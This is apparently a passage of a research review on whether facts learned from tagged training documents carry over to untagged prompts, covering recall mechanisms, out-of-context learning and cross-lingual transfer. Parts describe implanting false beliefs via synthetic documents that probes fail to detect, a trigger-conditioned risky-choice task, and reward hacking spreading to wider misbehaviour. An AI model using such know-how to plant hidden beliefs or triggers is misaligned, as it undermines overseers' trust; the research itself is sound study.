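Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact gets from the name to the answer. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and did the same for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore takes in the relation ("is owned by") before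 the subject ("Beats Music").

To see what the name's state contains, they also converted it into vocabulary words with the model's own output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of the early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. The conversion into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but that probably doesn't explain such a large reduction.

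The model then has to pick one attribute out of many. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the last token ranked the final answer first in at least one layer. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's state, so attention was selecting it and not just copying the top item. In about 30% of these cases, the parameters of an *attention head* (one of several attention units that run in parallel in each layer) also linked the subject to the answer directly, so some factual knowledge seems to be in attention as well as in the MLPs.

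### What later work confirmed and corrected

Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier pattern, in which early MLPs at the subject's name contributed most. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for this difference is mixed. Cutting those attention layers out of the restored computation barely reduced the effect, and attention again mattered more than the MLPs only when the experimenters set its output to zero directly.

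There is less support for the idea that a fact sits in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a name for the model to answer correctly. For a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the name's state in the other layers with the state from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those other layers to process Merkel's name.

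On average, the name needed no more processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. This agrees with the earlier accounts. But recall nearly always took several layers, and the model could often skip some in between. For about 80% of facts in each model, a different and deeper set of layers could also retrieve the fact. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models normally use these alternatives.

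The same general order has therefore held up across several model families. The model first builds up information at the subject's name, and later tokens then draw on it through attention. How much MLPs contribute varies between families, and a single fact can depend on parameters in many layers.

### Where the tag can enter

The tokens of Tilbrook's name and their embeddings are the same with or without a tag in front. MLPs process each token separately, so the tag can change how the model processes the name only if the name's tokens attend to it, directly or through tokens in between. (In models like GPT-2, which add a position embedding to each token, the tag also shifts every later token by one position, but any other extra word would do the same.) The last token of the prompt can also attend to the tag without going through the name.

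The closest available experiment uses years in place of tags. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Like a tag, the year comes before the name and changes which answer is right.

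When they blocked the name's tokens from attending to the year, the probability of the right answer fell, mainly in the early and middle layers. Blocking the last token from attending to the year also lowered it, from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the words in between had little effect. The two routes, through the name and directly to the last token, contributed almost independently and together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's effect. For political and other offices, 64% to 75% of the combined effect went through the name, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams.

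To see what the year had changed, they put the name's state from the prompt for one year into the prompt for another. The answer shifted towards the first year's club, while clubs from other years hardly moved. They then used other subjects to estimate a general signal for the year, one added to every name alike. It reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the combination of this person and this year.

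These models were trained on many texts in which Ronaldo's club depended on the year, so taking the year into account lowered their training loss. The experimenters also kept only facts for which a model correctly gave different answers for at least two years. The study therefore shows how a network can make an answer depend on an earlier word when training requires it. Tilbrook, by contrast, has one birthplace, and the posts that give it all carry the same tag.

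Words before a name can affect recall even when they have nothing to do with the fact. Meng and colleagues found that the lookup key for a name varied with the preceding text, so they averaged it over 50 random openings before making an edit. The difference is largest when nothing comes before the name. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) finds that, in edits that ruined the whole model, the key of a name at the very start of the input differed sharply from its average key after other words. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which normally place a special token before all text, did not have this problem until the experimenters removed that token. A tag could make a similar difference for a name that would otherwise open the text, but most untagged questions already have a few words before the name.

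### What gating a birthplace would take

None of these experiments traced a pretraining tag, so what they imply for Tilbrook is an inference. The lookup-table view of an MLP gives it a precise form. Let k(tagged) be the key that Tilbrook's name produces after the tag, and k(untagged) the key it produces without it. The gradient for the lookup matrix is the product of the key and the error at the layer's output. If the error points the same way in both contexts, this matrix's contribution to transfer is

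transfer ratio ≈ k(untagged) · k(tagged) / |k(tagged)|²

Suppose the tag adds a shift s to the key, at right angles to the untagged key. The ratio becomes |k(untagged)|² / (|k(untagged)|² + |s|²), the formula from the two-parameter model with γ = |s| / |k(untagged)|. The overlap of the gradients thus depends largely on how far the tag moves the key.

The tag could fully gate recall at this step only if the key after the tag were almost unrelated to the key without it, or if later layers cancelled the recalled value when the tag was missing. Neither would lower the loss on the forum posts, because they all carry the tag. But a lookup that ignored the year would answer at least one of the Ronaldo prompts wrong.

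The model could also recall "Tromsø" whenever it processes Tilbrook's name but output it only if the last token attends to the tag. But the attention heads that pick out birthplaces presumably do the same for people whose birthplaces appear in untagged text. The network would have to block the answer for Tilbrook without blocking it for everyone else, and nothing in the corpus penalises it for failing to. Both kinds of gate are also harder to build if several layers can supply the fact, as Hochman and colleagues found, because a gate on one layer might not block the others.

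Some gating could still arise as a by-product. A tag helps to predict tone and topic, so training encourages the model to carry information about it in the states of many later tokens, including names. If that makes the shift s large before the model is trained on the posts about Tilbrook, the gradient will tie part of what it stores about her birthplace to the shift, and that part will be missing when the tag is absent. The argument from recall therefore predicts substantial transfer only if the tag has a modest effect on the states of names.

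The methods that Niwa and colleagues used could test this. An experimenter would take the model's internal state at Tilbrook's name from a tagged prompt and put it into an untagged one. If "Tromsø" became much more likely, the tag was acting on the name. If it didn't, the experimenter could block attention from the last token to the tag in the tagged prompt. If that made "Tromsø" less likely, the tag was acting when the model picked out the answer.

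### A shift that applies everywhere

Fine-tuning sometimes has a simpler effect and moves a model's activations in nearly the same direction whatever the text is. Wang, Engels and colleagues found this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), where they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that test out-of-context learning, the use of information from training documents that is not in the prompt. In one task, the training examples gave distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and the test asked which city it was. In another, the training examples always chose the cautious option, and the test asked the model whether it was cautious.

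Wang and colleagues used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices. Training these on the MLP of a single layer often worked as well as training them on every layer, or better. They compared what the matrices added to the activations on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. For nearly all pairs of tokens, the added vectors lay along almost the same line, although their size and sign could differ. Training one fixed vector instead of the matrices also produced the out-of-context behaviour. They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of a concept such as caution, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes the activations towards it.

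A vector added to every token would act with or without a tag, so anything learned this way should have a transfer ratio near 1. This may help explain why Wichers and colleagues found ratios near 1 for traits such as playfulness. Facts are more complicated, because one vector can't supply different birthplaces for 500 people. In the city task, the directly trained vector was added only at the tokens of the code name. A vector tied to Tilbrook's name would still act without the tag, because the name is the same either way. The lookup tables that Meng and colleagues describe would supply such vectors for many names. Some of the knowledge might also sit in the name's embedding, since Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) taught models some relations between invented symbols by training only the symbols' embeddings (*Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context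 Representation Learning*).

Wang and colleagues also tested a task in which the model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. A fixed vector reached almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though they added it to the last token whether or not the trigger was present. They propose that the vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger, and attention then brings in information related to risk only when the trigger is there. Preliminary evidence supports this, since restoring the original model's queries in all layers removed the effect.

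However, the behaviour did not generalise out of context. Both the fine-tuned model and the version with LoRA did worse than the original model when asked about their own trigger, so this task can't show whether a fixed vector is enough for out-of-context learning about triggers.

The result means that a gate can be easy for a model to build, but not that tagged pretraining will produce one. The training examples in this task gave opposite answers with and without the trigger, so the model had to learn the difference, whereas the forum posts about Tilbrook contain no such contrast. The mechanism also seems better suited to behaviours than to facts, since the trigger only had to supply a single signal, which pushed the model towards risk.

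It is unclear how far the fixed-vector account extends to pretraining. The experiments were short fine-tuning runs that changed only the MLPs of one model, which had already learned about caution and real cities. When the experimenters trained LoRA on all layers, the model almost completely failed the out-of-context tests for cities and for a similar task about unnamed functions. Pretraining updates every layer, starts from random weights, and has to create the concepts that these vectors point towards.

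## Facts learned from documents and used in conversation

If a model assembles what it knows about Agnes Tilbrook as it processes her name, it should be able to use a fact from a forum post in a conversation that looks nothing like the forum. Studies of out-of-context learning test this by teaching a model something through documents and then questioning it in a different format. In the studies closest to tagged pretraining, only the documents are tagged.

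### Descriptions of chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and described each in a sentence. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on the descriptions and then asked 100 questions per chatbot, in prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. A model answering as Pangolin had to reply in German to a question about the weather without writing out any reasoning first, although no training document showed Pangolin answering anything.

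Training on 300 identical copies of each description did not work. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%, against 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they trained on 300 rewordings of each description, written by ChatGPT, accuracy rose to 17%, only slightly above the 14% a model would score by performing the same one of the seven tasks every time. Adding examples of other chatbots doing their tasks raised accuracy further, but only if the training data also contained paraphrases.

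Models could describe a chatbot's behavior much more easily than they could imitate it. With enough training data, even the smallest models could give the description in response to a new prompt, but larger models were better at acting on it. Answering a question about Tilbrook's birthplace requires only recall, so it is the easier kind of test. Twenty posts that each word the fact differently would probably still teach it better than one post copied twenty times.

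Knowledge from documents can also go unused until later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had already learned the descriptions, on requests for film reviews. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A second model, trained without the documents about Pangolin, never discovered the bonus.

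Later work looked for ways to teach facts more thoroughly and for the mechanism. Wang and colleagues, for example, traced some out-of-context results to a single vector.

### Invented documents behind a tag

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* takes paraphrasing much further. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters, taking the same claim for granted in all of them. Developers then fine-tune another model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

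Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant the false history of Relyvrio and 23 other false claims. For each claim they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, and a Claude model turned these into the 40,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each. The masked tag was `<DOCTAG>`. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the documents and an equal number of untagged web pages, then questioned the model in ordinary chat.

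The claims differed in how much they contradicted what the model already knew. Some were about events after its training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were false accounts of earlier events or plausible-sounding technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Tilbrook's birthplace is most like the events after the cutoff, because nothing in the untagged text contradicts it.

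"Belief" in these experiments means that the model answers and acts as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues measured it in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related work. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one test asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge, for instance when the prompt warns the model that its fine-tuning contained something false, or when a second model argues against the claim over four turns.
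- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements, according to a simple classifier called a *probe*.

The fine-tuned models did well on all three measures, except with the most extreme claims. They used the implanted claims in coding tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. In debates they often defended the claims, citing details from the invented documents. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. The model trained on the inverse cube law was less consistent. It applied the law to physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

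Models given the false claim only in their prompt also used it in related tasks, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights directly mostly failed to produce a belief that generalized.

The probes give some idea of how deeply the claims were stored. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. So in a case like Tilbrook's, such a probe may not distinguish a fact learned from tagged documents from one learned from untagged text.

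The gain from training is hard to interpret for events after the cutoff, which are the claims that most resemble Tilbrook's birthplace. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false versions often seemed more plausible to the model even before fine-tuning. The scores also exclude refusals, and on open-ended questions the fine-tuned models refused to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. The false accounts of earlier events give clearer evidence because the original model was trained on text that contradicted them.

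Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of a single description did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tests of whether the model connected the claim with its other knowledge.

### What the tag changed

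Slocum and colleagues compared versions of the recipe with and without the tag and found that it lowers salience but not belief. In the same comparison, they told the models that their recent fine-tuning had contained false information and asked them to guess what it was. Models trained on the documents alone could sometimes name the subject, but models trained with the web text and the tag almost never could.

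This comparison differs slightly from the transfer ratio, but it is closer to what a developer wants to know: how much knowledge the tag keeps out of ordinary conversation. For these claims, the tag kept out very little. The model could easily have learned to use the knowledge only when the tag was present, because the tagged documents in a run usually all concerned the same claim, and one tag-dependent shift in the activations could have carried much of that knowledge.

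The two-parameter model suggests why the tag reduced salience but not availability. Most of the invented documents mention the implanted subject early, so the model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to bring up that subject in any text. Slocum and colleagues found traces of this tendency in a small model trained without the tag. On 2,000 ordinary web passages, the average change in its activations pointed to words related to the claim. The untagged web pages in the training mixture are nearly all about other subjects, so the tendency raises the loss on them, and the tag lets the model distinguish the two kinds of text from the first word. But few of those pages discuss the claim itself, so training does little to make the model's answers about the claim depend on the tag.

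Although the claim had low salience, models often stated it when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the invented documents, which use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does.

Some researchers who use the method to build test models have had the opposite problem. Their models answered direct questions about an implanted fact but ignored it in tasks where it mattered. When they dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text too, the fact seemed to come up more readily. This impression comes from practice, not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the salience scores. Putting the planned test's prompts in front of the training documents, where they in effect served as the tag, helped most, although it made some models write like web pages instead of answering like assistants.

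Sutradhar and Roger used a tag that, unlike DOCTAG, states the claim, so the model can read it instead of recalling it. They tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by putting claims it had not been trained on in the tag and counting how often it acted on a claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on documents about 100 claims, and 86% after training on documents about 10,000 claims. For comparison, they trained 25 models in the usual way, each on 10,000 untagged documents about a single claim. These models held to their claims more firmly when a user pushed back, but they lost much of their ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which the model trained with tags mostly kept.

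That training also affected how the model processed untagged statements, even though the mixture included ordinary instructions. Sutradhar and Roger converted activations from the model's middle layers into words as it discussed a false statement, then counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These words almost vanished when the statement was inside the tag, and were still less common than in the original model when it was in the prompt outside the tag.

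### Facts that don't affect behaviour

Not every experiment has reproduced the strong results on related tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted their sentiment on direct questions, but not on loosely related ones. It also did not change their behaviour in downstream tasks. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did change models' behaviour in a downstream task.

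The two sets of results may not conflict. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F needs a temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and it can use the implanted one. Documents about factory farming give a model facts relevant to a judgement, but it can complete the task without them. The kind of claim and how closely the task relates to it probably matter at least as much as the method.

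*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to use the same recipe to change what a model later learns from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Models that learn to reward hack can start misbehaving in other ways. The experimenters trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents, with a masked DOCTAG and an equal share of ordinary text. The documents said that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, although putting a similar message in the prompt during training had worked in earlier research. A model can evidently take in many documents about a behaviour without those documents controlling how later training on the behaviour generalises.

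### Tags that mark reliable sources

DOCTAG doesn't indicate whether a document is true, but pretraining tags often do, because developers use them to mark quality and flagged pages may contain more errors than the rest. A model could then learn to absorb less information from documents with one tag than from documents with another.

Berglund and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They described 60 invented chatbots twice, once after the name of a news source called TechNews and once, with a different task, after BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots they also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two. They then asked the model what the other 20 do. The model had learned from the untagged descriptions which source to follow. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the untagged descriptions agreed with TechNews for all 40 chatbots, 92% when they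 agreed with it for 75%, and 60% when they agreed with each source equally often.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether such a lesson changes how a model learns from new documents. They gave about 4,000 famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random string used as the tag. They fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on these definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with another tag never did.

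In the next stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, with the same two tags. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked untagged questions about these aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learns. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It shrank when they weakened the link between the tag and the truth in the earlier stage, and disappeared when there was no link.

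The model still learned something from the unreliable source. In the earlier stage, aliases with false definitions led to slightly worse answers than aliases with no definition, even though the training loss favored ignoring the false definitions.

When the test asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the alias's definition had carried a tag it had never seen before than if it had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data in a single stage. Still, the result suggests that a random string does not by itself stop a model from learning what follows it, and that any such effect has to come from what the model has learned about the string in training.

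They also measured the overlap that the shared-weights argument depends on. Before the model trained on the new definitions, they compared the gradient for each definition with the gradients for questions about the same person, using *cosine similarity*, which is the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The tag therefore changed how far a training step on a definition would move the answers to untagged questions, even though all the weights were shared.

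The difference seems to arise while the model is learning rather than when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's activations during a question. The probe failed when definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, so the model's use of a definition probably didn't depend on retrieving its tag. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so a different mechanism may operate there.

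The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, but the datasets were artificial and very unlike web text, and the tags marked truth much more sharply than a toxicity or quality score would. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their invented documents to quote well-known institutions, fictional ones or none, and found no clear effect of apparent reliability. Those documents contained no evidence that one kind of source was more often right. A quality tag in pretraining probably lies between these two cases, so it would lower the transfer ratio for facts somewhat without bringing it near zero.

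### Documents labelled false

Explicit labels, which should be a stronger signal than a random string, did little to weaken models' belief in plausible claims from invented documents. Slocum and colleagues put a sentence before each document saying that it was synthetic and that developers had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In another version they also listed which parts were false. They tried announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan" as well. These labels weakened belief only in the most extreme claims.

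An instruction to pretend worked better, and the result depended on the format:

| Label during training | Plausible claims | Most extreme claims |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the document is synthetic and false | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| The same, with a list of the false parts | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, above a document | Weaker belief on the most demanding test | No belief |
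| Instruction to pretend, as the system prompt of a chat | No belief | No belief |

In the most demanding test, the model read full accounts of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely. None of the tests included the label, so the table shows how much the labelled text affected unlabelled conversation.

When Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate the fake documents, it rated many of them highly artificial, even without a label. But a gradient step has no stage at which the model can accept or reject a claim. The label can make a difference only by changing the activations during training, and a warning sentence seems to change them too little to stop the model from later using what it learned from the documents.

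Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend works because chat models already have a way of processing role-play, which absorbs the change from training and is inactive in ordinary conversation. In the two-parameter model, that corresponds to a tag with a large γ. A simpler possibility is that the model had less to store in its weights because it could copy much of what it needed from the system prompt, which contained the full account of the false world. But the second label also summarised the false claims, and the model still believed the plausible ones, which favours the role-play explanation.

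The result for documents is the discouraging one for a developer who wants to confine unwanted facts to a tag, because pretraining text resembles documents much more than it resembles chats with a system prompt. Even an accurate label in plain English did little to keep a plausible claim out of ordinary conversation.

### Word order and facts from separate documents

A fact can be unavailable in conversation for reasons unrelated to tags. Berglund and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not make it more likely to give his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. It happens because predicting the sentence requires the model to get from the name to the office, so the gradient strengthens the association in that direction and not in reverse.

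The same limit appeared in the experiments with aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, alias and person's name. When the alias came after the name, the model did very poorly on questions that gave the alias and asked for the name. The difference between reliable and unreliable tags also disappeared, because the model had learned almost nothing in the direction from alias to name.

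Word order in the training documents can mislead anyone who measures transfer. If every forum post puts the town before Tilbrook's name, the model may fail an untagged question about her birthplace, and a tester might conclude that the model can use the fact only when the tag is present. If the model also fails with the tag in the prompt, the gains with and without the tag are both zero, and the transfer ratio is undefined. Pretraining text usually states a widely discussed fact in several word orders, so the problem is worst for rare facts, for which a developer may also have few tagged documents.

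Combining facts from separate documents is harder still. Berglund and colleagues added documents saying which fictional company made each chatbot, for example that Latent had released Pangolin. They then asked, without naming Pangolin, how Latent's assistant would reply. The model had to connect the company with the chatbot and the chatbot with German, though no document contained both facts. The best model scored 9%. GPT-3 answered most questions in German with one particular prompt, so it could make the connection, but not reliably.

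That seems at odds with the bakery budgets that Slocum and colleagues obtained from a claim about oven temperature, but the two tests differ in what the model has to combine. To estimate a bakery's costs, the model combines one newly learned claim with a great deal of older knowledge, and it can write out the steps. To answer the question about Latent, it has to combine two new facts and answer immediately. If each tagged document gives only one step of a procedure, a model may recall each step when asked about it and still fail to put the procedure together in a single answer. Written reasoning could remove much of that difficulty, because the model can recall one step, write it down and use it as the prompt for the next.

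## Transfer across languages and formats

Language models encounter the same content in different forms even without tags. A fact can appear in English and in Arabic, or in a biography and in a quiz question. If a model learns a fact in only one form, researchers can test whether it can use the fact in the other. The same question arises when a model learns a fact only from tagged documents and the tag is then absent, and some of the experiments on languages are unusually well controlled.

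Sometimes a model learns the same content separately for each form, which Howe and Wingate call *compartmentalization*. This wastes training data, because the model learns nothing about one form from text in the other, and it wastes parameters, because the model stores the same content more than once. If a tag had this effect, the twenty forum posts that give Agnes Tilbrook's birthplace would not help the model answer an ordinary question about it.

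### Facts in two languages

Sharing only the upper layers can be enough for a model to transfer language skills from one language to another, but this doesn't show that it is enough to transfer facts. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), models learned a task in English and were then tested on it in another language. They still did reasonably well when each language had its own parameters in the bottom three layers, and they fell to chance only when the embeddings and the bottom six layers were separate. The paper concludes that parameter sharing is the key ingredient. But its tasks, such as finding the names in a sentence, test skill with language, and a model can find names in two languages without being able to use in one a fact that it learned in the other.

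Gaber and colleagues tested directly whether facts transfer between languages. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and used a language model to write 200 to 300 short documents about each fact in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these into the pretraining text of bilingual models so that documents about each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all 16 combinations. Then they tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages. They spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so the English and Arabic versions of a name shared no tokens.

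To find out what the reading was worth, they fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B + ε

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model read about the fact in languages A and B. The coefficient β_A is the gain in accuracy per exposure in the language of the question, β_B is the gain per exposure in the other language, α is the accuracy that the line predicts with no exposure, and ε is whatever the line doesn't explain. The *cross-lingual equivalence score* is the ratio of the two gains, as a percentage:

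score (from B to A) = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means that training on a fact in Arabic helps a model answer an English question about it as much as training on the fact in English does. A score of 0% means that the Arabic training doesn't help at all. Gaber and colleagues usually report the average of the two directions.

In one run with English and Arabic, the fit for English questions gave a β_A of 0.00049 and a β_B of about 0.000003. According to this fit, 1,000 English documents about a fact raised accuracy by 49 percentage points and 1,000 Arabic documents by 0.3 points, so the score was 0.64%.

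The transfer ratio is closely related to this score, but differs mainly in comparing two kinds of question rather than two kinds of training document. A score of 75% means roughly the same as a ratio of 0.75.

For English and Arabic, the average score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% at the smaller size. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so that score is indistinguishable from zero. Gaber and colleagues warn against reading anything into differences of a few points, so the apparent improvement with size is also uncertain.

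However, a 360-million-parameter model trained on both languages predicted English text slightly better than one trained on the English half alone. Something it learned from Arabic was therefore useful in English, even though the invented facts did not carry over. The earlier results on language skills are compatible with an almost complete failure to transfer facts.

### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these could block transfer. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They split text into tokens the same way in both copies, but gave every token in the second copy a new number and its own embedding. A sentence about Arqous has the same words in the same order in both copies, but the model has to learn which tokens correspond.

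It failed to do so, with scores of −2.6% at 360 million parameters and −1.5% at 7 billion. Slightly negative scores are noise and mean zero. Even when the two copies were identical apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%.

Gaber and colleagues then varied how much the embeddings of matching tokens had in common. They either made the two copies share a fixed part of each embedding throughout training, or gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start and let training change them.

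| Embeddings of matching tokens | Equivalence score |
|---|---|
| Separate | −2.6% |
| 20% in common | 8.6% |
| 50% in common | 82.7% |
| 90% in common | 95.8% |
| 99.9% in common | 99.0% |
| Identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

In all rows, the two copies share the attention and MLP parameters of every layer. But the score ranges from zero to almost 100% depending only on the embeddings, so sharing the layers is not enough for facts to transfer.

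The lookup-table view of an MLP suggests why. If the name "Arqous" enters the network as unrelated vectors in the two copies, the MLP probably produces unrelated keys for them, with an inner product close to zero. Both copies use the same table, but training on the first copy stores the fact under a key that the second copy never produces.

The embeddings fit this account. The small model with separate embeddings had learned the structure of English twice without aligning the two versions. The average cosine similarity between matching tokens was only 0.012, where random pairing gives 0. Yet words that were close together in one copy tended to be close together in the other. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a single linear map from one set of embeddings to the other, the similarity rose to 0.56 on words they had not used for fitting.

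This was a failure of training, because a better solution exists. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting embeddings, their models learned to predict text as efficiently as a model with a single vocabulary. Ordinary training from random starting embeddings did not reach that solution, even when run for a very long time.

Starting from matched embeddings did not guarantee that facts would transfer. The 78.6% in the table is about 20 points below the score with almost fully shared embeddings, and Gaber and colleagues conclude that training makes the embeddings of matching tokens diverge. Howe and Wingate found no such drop, but they measured how well the model predicted text, and a model can do this well even when some facts fail to transfer.

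Much of the transfer can come from a few common tokens. When the two copies shared only the most frequent 2% of their tokens, which make up half of all running text, the score was 59.9%. Sharing 8% of tokens gave a score of 66.9% when those tokens made up 69% of the text, and 51.7% when they made up 47%. The shared tokens also have to mean the same thing in both copies. When both copies used the same set of tokens but each token stood for a different piece of a word in the second copy, the score was again −2.6%.

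The exact percentages depend on the method. Each score comes from a single training run, and a straight line fits poorly because accuracy levels off with more exposures. When Gaber and colleagues fitted a curve instead, the score for embeddings that were identical at the start fell from 78.6% to 45.1%, and the score for embeddings with 99.9% in common fell from 99.0% to 87.7%. Scores in the middle of the range were also lower when common human names replaced the invented words. The score for separate embeddings, which matters most for the shared-weights argument, stayed close to zero under every method.

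### Giving two real languages one vocabulary

If separate vocabularies are the obstacle, putting two real languages into one vocabulary should help. Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. In a 360-million-parameter model, this raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. The same method raised the score for Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%.

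Most of this gain came from the match in meaning. The score was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary, which replaced Arabic words with the wrong English words, and −0.3% when the Arabic words were spelled in Latin letters.

Even so, Arabic documents lost most of their value when the questions were in English. The improvement looks even smaller on the fitted curve, from 0.15% to 0.49%. Names may be one reason for the loss. The method spells out words missing from the dictionary letter by letter, presumably including the invented names, so the model would still have seen "Arqous" spelled two ways. Tilbrook's name, by contrast, has the same tokens in tagged and untagged text.

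Another approach is to mix translated words into ordinary sentences, so that the model has to predict one language from the other. This worked well for the two copies of English, where mixing words in 60% of documents gave a score of 71.8%. For English and Arabic, the score never exceeded 2.2%.

Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, report better results from a similar method. They trained models mostly on English with a small amount of German, French, Chinese or Hindi, and replaced up to 70% of the words in most of the English documents with translations. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average scores on question-answering and similar tasks rose by about one point in the second language and fell by 1.3 to 3.5 points in English.

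Both findings can be right. Sedova and colleagues did not control which language taught the model each answer, so the gains they measured could come from the model's better command of the smaller language. The equivalence score removes that effect because it compares exposures in the other language with exposures in the language of the question.

### Learning to translate without learning to share

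Howe and Wingate tested whether a model would unify its copies of a language if its training data showed that they matched. They used two to eight copies of one vocabulary and models of up to about a billion parameters. In part of the training data, each passage appeared first in one copy and then in another. They compared the loss on new text in each copy with the loss of a model that had only one vocabulary.

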